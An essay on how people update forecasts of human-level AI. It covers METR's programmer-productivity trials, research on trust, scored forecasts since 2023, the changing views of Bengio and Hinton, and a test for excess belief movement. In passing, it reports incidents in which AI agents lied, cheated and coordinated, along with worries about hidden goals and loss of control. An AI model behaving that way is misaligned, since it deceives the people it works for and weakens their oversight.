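The researchers found the same pattern where people had real money at stake, in more than five million sports-betting transactions and four million daily prices of stock-index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak evidence about it, and too little near the end, when news was strong evidence. If forecasts of human-level AI behave similarly, people who think it is decades away will make too much of each week's news, and may then react too slowly once the evidence is strong. The comparison is loose, since traders learn the outcome much sooner than these forecasters would.

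### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR directly tested whether people can tell how an AI tool affects their work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

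The developers in METR's study forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Their tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The outside experts METR asked were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% reduction and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

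The programmers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they weren't bad at judging their work in general. But they did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody could see how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for working faster.

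Becker and colleagues think AI slowed these programmers down partly because they already knew their projects well, the projects were large, and the tools were unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Other programmers might well have saved time, especially on small new projects or in code they did not know.

The trial tested how well people judge their own speed, not how well they judge what AI will be able to do in ten years or whether it will be safe. A programmer who wrongly thinks that Cursor saved her an hour can still have a sensible forecast of AI progress. But the result weakens claims like "this makes me so much faster", even from honest experts with many hours of practice. It weakens claims like Shumer's, that he left his computer and came back to a finished app, less, because he could at least see whether the app was there.

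In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, which used newer tools and included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the original programmers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new programmers it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI saved any time.

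METR calls the figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helped most, so METR believes the true gain is larger and programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. It describes its data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The programmers' reluctance to give up AI is not strong evidence either, because the earlier group also thought AI was saving them time.

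### Reacting too little

People can also feel too little. One cause is habituation, in which a response fades with repeated exposure. A participant in METR's second experiment compared doing too much work "the old fashioned way" to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Tools that had recently seemed remarkable had become routine, although they were just as capable as before.

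Someone who stays calm when a new model comes out may have expected it and shortened her timeline years ago, in which case her calm is reasonable because she has little left to learn. Someone else may be just as calm because she was astonished by ChatGPT in December 2022 and got used to it by the following spring, without ever working out what it implied. The two would have made different predictions before the release. A person who measures progress only by her surprise can also miss a big change that comes in small steps. Ten modest improvements may never alarm her, even if she would have been terrified to see them all arrive in one day.

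People also react too little when they decide that whatever a machine has just achieved never required intelligence. Sometimes they are right, as they probably were about Deep Blue's chess. But conservation of expected evidence limits how often anyone can say this. If a machine's failure to explain a joke was evidence that human-level AI was far away, then its success has to be evidence that human-level AI is nearer. A critic who wants to discard the test afterwards should explain what he has learned about how the machine passed it, because if his only reason is that the machine passed, he is protecting his old view.

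Visible mistakes can also reduce people's trust in a machine more than they should. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. According to earlier work described in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people think a system is less accurate when it makes errors on easy tasks than when it makes them on hard ones. This makes sense for judging a colleague, because a person who can't count the letters in a word is unlikely to write good software. But a language model that can't count them may still write good software, so its failure at counting is weak evidence about its programming.

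People also keep judging AI by outdated models. Someone who quotes METR's 19% slowdown as a fact about AI in general, rather than about the tools of early 2025, makes the same mistake as someone who still judges AI by a free chatbot they tried in 2023. Becker and colleagues warned in 2025 that newer systems might speed up the same programmers on the same projects, and within a year METR thought this had probably happened. The trial's evidence about self-deception is less dated, since people have presumably changed less than the tools.

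### Beliefs before and after use

A few recent studies measured what people thought about AI before and after they used it. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, October 2026) studied student teams that wrote short research proposals, some with AI and some without. Afterwards, students on the AI teams rated AI as more helpful and capable than they had expected, but it had saved them less time than expected, and they were slightly less confident about using it in research. The AI teams had only 19 students in total, so the directions of these changes are more informative than their sizes. Human reviewers gave both kinds of proposal the same average score, 3.6 out of 5. The students' sense that AI had helped may still have been right, since the two kinds of team mostly worked on different questions.

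*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) reports much larger changes among pupils who designed their own chatbots. Their awareness that chatbots make things up rose by 1.27 standard deviations in middle school and 1.18 in high school. Their tendency to see AI as humanlike also rose slightly in both groups, but not by a statistically significant amount. If that holds up, it fits the ELIZA effect, because the pupils learned about chatbots' faults without coming to see them as less humanlike. But the pupils also had lessons, and comparing their scores before and after can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of using chatbots.

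Two other experiments assigned people at random but took no measurements before they used the AI. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), people who discussed a common misconception with an AI trusted AI more afterwards than people who read a textbook did, by 0.57 points (95% interval 0.18 to 0.95). People who had a neutral conversation with an AI also trusted AI more than the textbook readers did, by 0.49 points (0.10 to 0.87). So a single conversation can probably raise trust, even when it isn't about AI.

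*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment with Microsoft's Copilot, asked people for their views after each of two tasks. Belief in AI as a "thought partner" rose by 0.24 points between the tasks in one group and 0.08 in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspected that the first task had lowered people's opinions, which were then returning to their starting level. Without a measurement from before the first task, this is a guess, but it is a good reason not to treat a reaction right after a session as a settled view.

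These studies are about trust, usefulness and understanding, not people's estimates of when human-level AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. To learn whether hands-on use distorts those estimates, researchers could ask people for them shortly before a major release, then let half the group use the new model while the other half only read its test results. They would ask everyone again the next day and three months later. If the users changed their estimates much more than the readers did, then gradually returned to their original estimates without learning anything new, mood probably caused most of the difference. If the users kept their new estimates and also predicted the model's successes and failures better than the readers did, they had probably learned something that the test results left out.

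## What the record since 2023 shows

We can now check the accuracy of some 2023 forecasts against later events. But to judge whether a forecaster was consistent, we need a record of how her estimates changed, which few people keep.

### A window that opens in 2028

In 2023, Bengio forecast with 90% confidence that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. It is too early to score the forecast, and until 2028 only an early arrival could count against it. Some people think that has already happened. Sequoia declared in January 2026 that AGI was here, and if it was right, Bengio's range starts two years too late.

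Bengio may no longer expect human-level AI to arrive on a date that anyone could check against his forecast. Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* that Bengio told a summit in India in February 2026 that it was now "meaningless" to think of AGI reaching human levels, because systems would be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways" and still dangerous in the wrong hands. If he is right, people may still disagree in 2043 about whether the event he forecast has happened.

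Even a clear result would be weak evidence about Bengio's judgement. Suppose everyone agrees in 2035 that human-level AI has arrived. Bengio gave 90% to a range of years that includes 2035, and a more cautious forecaster might have given it 45%. The Bayes factor in favour of Bengio's view would then be 2, the same as for the theory that a coin has two heads rather than being fair after it lands heads once.

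### Progress since GPT-4

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, timed with skilled people, that the model completes half the time. In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase in the 29 months between their releases, or a doubling about every five months. In March 2026 a correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which is small relative to the overall increase. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

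AI has made similar progress in mathematics. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

These results support Bengio's view in 2023 that researchers might soon give machines deliberate reasoning. A system that solves olympiad problems seems to have a good deal of it, although AI companies built that system by a different method from the one he was developing. The results also support the expectation that the trend of 2020 would continue, and they count against the prediction that later models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not.

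LeCun can interpret the same results differently. He had said that important ideas were missing, and companies did go beyond plain scaling when they used rewards to train models to reason at length before answering. Other ideas may still be missing. METR's tasks are also mostly in software and have clear goals, while most jobs involve months-long projects and unwritten instructions. The record therefore makes Bengio's timeline more plausible without confirming it, and it provides much less evidence about his worry over control.

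### Forecasters who expected too little

Some of the best evidence about accuracy comes from forecasts made just before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament on threats to humanity in which 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of predicting events. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, which makes these forecasts good examples of calculated estimates.

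By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
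| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters badly. Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling curves more than two years earlier, so the forecasters could have raised their estimates further before recording them. For people with estimates this low, the new models of 2023 were informative, and a large change of mind about the speed of progress was reasonable.

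It is harder to say how much better the experts did, because that depends on how closely the four outcomes were linked. If the outcomes were independent, the experts gave the whole set a probability about 65 times as high as the superforecasters did. But all four had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models. If that cause fully determined them, each group's probability for the set would equal its probability for the outcome it considered least likely, and the ratio would be only about 4. The true ratio is probably between these two figures.

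The same forecasters were too optimistic about green energy, so the tournament doesn't show that careful forecasters always expect too little of technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple program that extended existing trends.

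The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Having foreseen the olympiad gold is therefore little reason to trust someone more about extinction. Forecasts of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists may test longer-range judgement. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

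More recent forecasts also seem to have underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A listener who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

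Todd's comparison suggests that listeners needed to discount executives' forecasts of near-term capabilities only a little. This doesn't mean the executives' looser announcements about AGI deserve the same trust. Todd also judged that his own March 2025 essay, which some readers had dismissed as hype, had been too cautious.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton's best-known mistake was to expect too much of AI. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

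In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. They used AI for jobs such as measuring organs and picking out urgent scans. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

That defence is partly fair, since radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures. But Hinton's advice was about whether to train people for the whole job. Even the narrower claim was far too early. In 2021 software could match specialists on some findings but could not read the whole range of scans a radiologist sees.

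In his 2016 forecast about radiologists, Hinton had gone from a striking success at one task, recognising images, to a conclusion about an occupation. His 2023 reasoning about PaLM's joke looks similar, so the earlier mistake is a reason to be careful with it, but a weak one. People still talk about the 2016 forecast because a famous man made it and it failed, whereas the tournament organisers chose their questions before anyone knew the answers. Hinton has probably erred in the other direction too, since he later decided that his old estimate of 30 to 50 years for machines smarter than people was too long.

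The two kinds of error are compatible because forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tests with clear answers, while Hinton overestimated how quickly that ability would replace people at work. Anyone forecasting human-level AI has to make both kinds of judgement.

### What Hinton forecast later

In August 2025, at a conference in Las Vegas, Hinton called 5 to 20 years "a reasonable bet" for AGI. He had given the same range in May 2023, so his dates had moved from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045. If he had learned nothing in those two years, the dates should have stayed the same and the range should have shrunk to roughly 3 to 18 years.

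He didn't mean that progress had slowed. That December he told CNN that AI had "progressed even faster than I thought" and that he was "probably more worried" than when he left Google. "Five to 20 years" therefore seems to mean that it may be soon and he doesn't know when. His estimate of the risk fell from 50% in 2023 to 10% to 20% more recently, even though he felt more worried.

Hinton also found some reason for hope. In Las Vegas he suggested that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, extending his example of a baby controlling its mother. He had no method for doing this, so he offered an idea of what to look for but little evidence that alignment is easier than he had thought.

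### Bengio's optimism and his shorter timeline

Bengio described his later changes of mind more fully. In October 2025 he said that major risks from AI might appear in five to ten years (Fortune, 2025). Three months later he said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" (Goldman, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, 2026). He had felt "desperate" in 2023 because he had no idea how to solve the problem, but he was now very confident that people could build AI systems without hidden goals.

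His reason was a design he calls Scientist AI, which his nonprofit LawZero is developing. Companies train current models to imitate people and then to produce answers that people rate highly, and he thinks both stages can give a model goals that nobody intended. A Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely statements are to be true and, like a weather model, would have no stake in the answer. Developers could use it to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. Bengio later extended the design to systems that choose their own actions according to such predictions.

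In April 2026 he told Wiblin, a podcast host, that his growing confidence came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work on the conditions under which the design would be safe. This was a calculated update about the difficulty of alignment, not about timelines. Other people should probably update less than he did, because when he spoke to Wiblin he had not yet published the mathematics, he was raising money for the project, and critics doubted that the design would work as well in practice as in theory or arrive in time. Goldman notes he admitted that few others concerned about catastrophic risk shared his view.

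Bengio was more hopeful about avoiding loss of control of AI because he now saw a way to do it. But this made him think it even more likely that a small group would use AI to seize power, which still worried him greatly. He also told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable to him. On that view, he would do much the same work at 5% as at 50%, so the exact size of his update matters less for his decisions than for ours.

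Bengio's timeline then shortened. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, his *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* treated that summer's incidents as cases of misalignment. Days later he said humanity was "losing control" of the technology, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). In November he said he expected things to go wrong earlier than he had before the attack. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos had already moved his expectation earlier. LawZero had switched to shorter-term goals as a result, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

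Bengio's expressions of despair and hope don't contradict each other, because they are about different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he is 80% sure his method would work. He gives it a 60% chance of being ready in time if dangerous systems are eight years away, and 30% if they are four years away. When his timeline shortens from eight years to four, his estimated chance of having a working method in time falls from 48% to 24%, even though he is still 80% sure the method would work. He has also said that he remains an optimist by nature.

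Bengio also told Wiblin that reason alone is too weak for most people to overcome the wish to feel good about their work, and that love for his children had helped him do it in 2023. He then talked to people who thought things would be fine, hoping they could reassure him, but they didn't convince him. If he remembers this correctly, he handled a felt update roughly as one should, because the feeling made him look at the question and he then tried to find out whether the feeling was wrong.

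### A test that doesn't need the outcome

If someone's estimates keep rising and falling, we can ask whether they move too much without knowing who is right. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure two things. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence:

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is a person's credence, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who changes her mind a lot should therefore, on average, be becoming more certain.

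The proof takes one line. When a credence moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

By conservation of expected evidence, q must equal p on average, so the right-hand side averages to zero.

For example, suppose you are estimating the probability that two coins will both land heads. You start at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first lands tails, you drop to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, you go to 50% and then to either 100% or zero, a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

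Now imagine a researcher who gives the probability of an AI catastrophe as 30%, then 60%, 35%, 65% and 40% after successive releases. Her movement is

0.30² + 0.25² + 0.30² + 0.25² = 0.305

Someone who starts at 30% has an uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the most movement she should expect on average, even if she ends up knowing the answer for certain. This researcher has already moved more than that, yet her uncertainty has risen to 0.24. If she updates perfectly from now on, she should still expect another 0.24 of movement.

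The researcher's movement of 0.305 is above the expected 0.21, but 0.21 is only an average, and a rational person can exceed it. Because movement is never negative, an average of 0.21 allows it to reach 0.305 up to 69% of the time. A stricter bound in the same paper implies that a rational person who starts at 30% has less than a 5% chance of moving more than about 2.5 in total. The researcher would need 33 swings like hers to reach that total. Augenblick and Rabin think the true threshold is lower, but four swings would still not be enough to show that she updated irrationally.

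Over many series, good and bad luck should average out. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved unusually far on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair passed the test on average. In their card experiments, Augenblick and colleagues found that people tend to read too much into weak evidence, which would produce this kind of excess movement.

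The forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too little progress, which is consistent with this result because a person can overreact to each week's news and still expect too little progress throughout. The test also can't show that someone moved too little on a single question, because a rational person may receive her evidence in many tiny steps.

The test is also poor at catching a single large jump. Someone who went from 50% to 75% on every question she considered would pass, even though changes that always go the same way break the rules of rational updating. Bengio's assumed jump from 10% to 90% is a movement of 0.64 from a starting uncertainty of 0.09. By this test, a rational forecaster should make such a jump at most 14% of the time, a looser limit than the 11% that follows from the size of the jump alone.

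### Dates that moved both ways

Most public forecasts about AI are dates, and they have moved both earlier and later. Todd noted in a March 2025 essay that on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, the predicted date for AGI had moved in four years from around 2070 to around 2030. By July 2026 it had slipped slightly, to October 2032, even though most forecasters had been underestimating progress. This may be partly because the question requires a system that can also assemble a model car, and better language models don't necessarily make better robots.

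The AI Futures Project, a research group, also moved its forecasts later. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding. At the end of 2025, the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his forecast was now "around 2030". The group's new forecast for superintelligence was 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Kokotajlo added that the group's forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario, so the change was smaller than the headlines implied. Meanwhile, researchers' forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys have moved steadily earlier.

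It would be a mistake to apply the test to these dates and conclude that someone changed their mind too often, because a median can move a long way when a credence barely changes. Someone who gives 51% to AGI arriving in 2030 and 49% to 2060 has a median of 2030. If slightly discouraging news changes those numbers to 49% and 51%, her median moves thirty years, but the movement in her credence is only 0.02², or 0.0004.

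Average dates cause a different problem because they have no fixed limits, whereas a credence must stay between 0 and 1. A large revision may therefore be normal for someone who was very unsure to begin with. Augenblick and Rabin show that the test still works if we know how unsure she was. Her expected movement, in squared years, must equal the expected fall in her variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of ten years, she should expect 100 squared years of movement before she learns the answer, enough for one ten-year revision or 25 two-year ones. If she had put the average date at 2070 with a standard deviation of 40 years, a single jump to 2030 would be no more movement than she should expect.

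A further complication with Metaculus is that different people forecast at different times. Forecasters who want others to check their consistency should therefore keep recording the probability that the same carefully defined event will happen by a fixed date, such as 2040.

### Reactions planned in October 2023

After skimming Carlsmith's essay, one forum user wrote *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, which they called speculative and unfinished. It lists developments the user expected, some with probabilities, and how much they should change their mind if each expectation proves wrong. The table scores six predictions that are clear enough to judge, the last of which comes from a reply to a reader.

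| Prediction for the end of 2024 | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Major moves on AI by the US government | 70% | Yes. President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopt policies that tie safety measures to a model's abilities | 70% | Yes. They did so in December 2023 and May 2024 |
| Misuse of AI causes concrete damage | 65% | Yes. Fraudsters used a deepfake video call to take about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup |
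| Misuse causes hundreds of deaths or hundreds of millions of dollars of damage | 10% | No known case |
| A notable advance in supervising AI systems, within six months | 75% | Yes. In an experiment published in February 2024, debates between models helped weaker judges find the right answer |
| A model reaches the third level of Anthropic's safety policy | Over 40% | No. Anthropic first applied that level's protections in May 2025 |

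A common score for such forecasts is the average squared gap between each probability and the result, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. These six average about 0.09 if we count the last as 40%. The writer also gave 65% to significant, publicly known AI interference in the 2024 US election. That forecast is hard to judge because foreign groups did use AI, but it didn't seem to matter much. Counting it as a miss raises the average to about 0.14, which is still good for such a short list.

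The planned reactions are more unusual than the predictions. The writer would have made a "medium update" towards worry if OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not both adopted safety policies, and would have become slightly more confident in short timelines if Google's Gemini had been much better than GPT-4. The writer would have been slightly reassured if AI agents were still as poor at the end of 2024 as in 2023. In fact, both companies adopted policies, Gemini performed about as well as GPT-4, and agents improved but did not operate independently on the internet. By this plan, the writer should have ended 2024 about as worried as before, however impressive the year's demonstrations felt.

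The plan would have been easier to follow with numbers. The writer gave no overall risk estimate, and "medium" could mean almost anything. Suppose the estimate had been 20%, and that adopting safety policies, which was 70% likely, would have lowered it to 19%. Not adopting them should then have raised it to about 22.3%, so that the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, was 20%. Working this out in 2023 would have shown whether "medium" was the right word.

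The writer worried that the exercise could also do harm, because someone who has planned her reactions may respond badly to an event she did not foresee. A small unforeseen event happened almost at once, when a reader argued that lack of knowledge might not be what stops people from making biological weapons, so a chatbot that supplied knowledge might not add much danger. The writer looked at the paper the reader mentioned, became much less certain, and said so.
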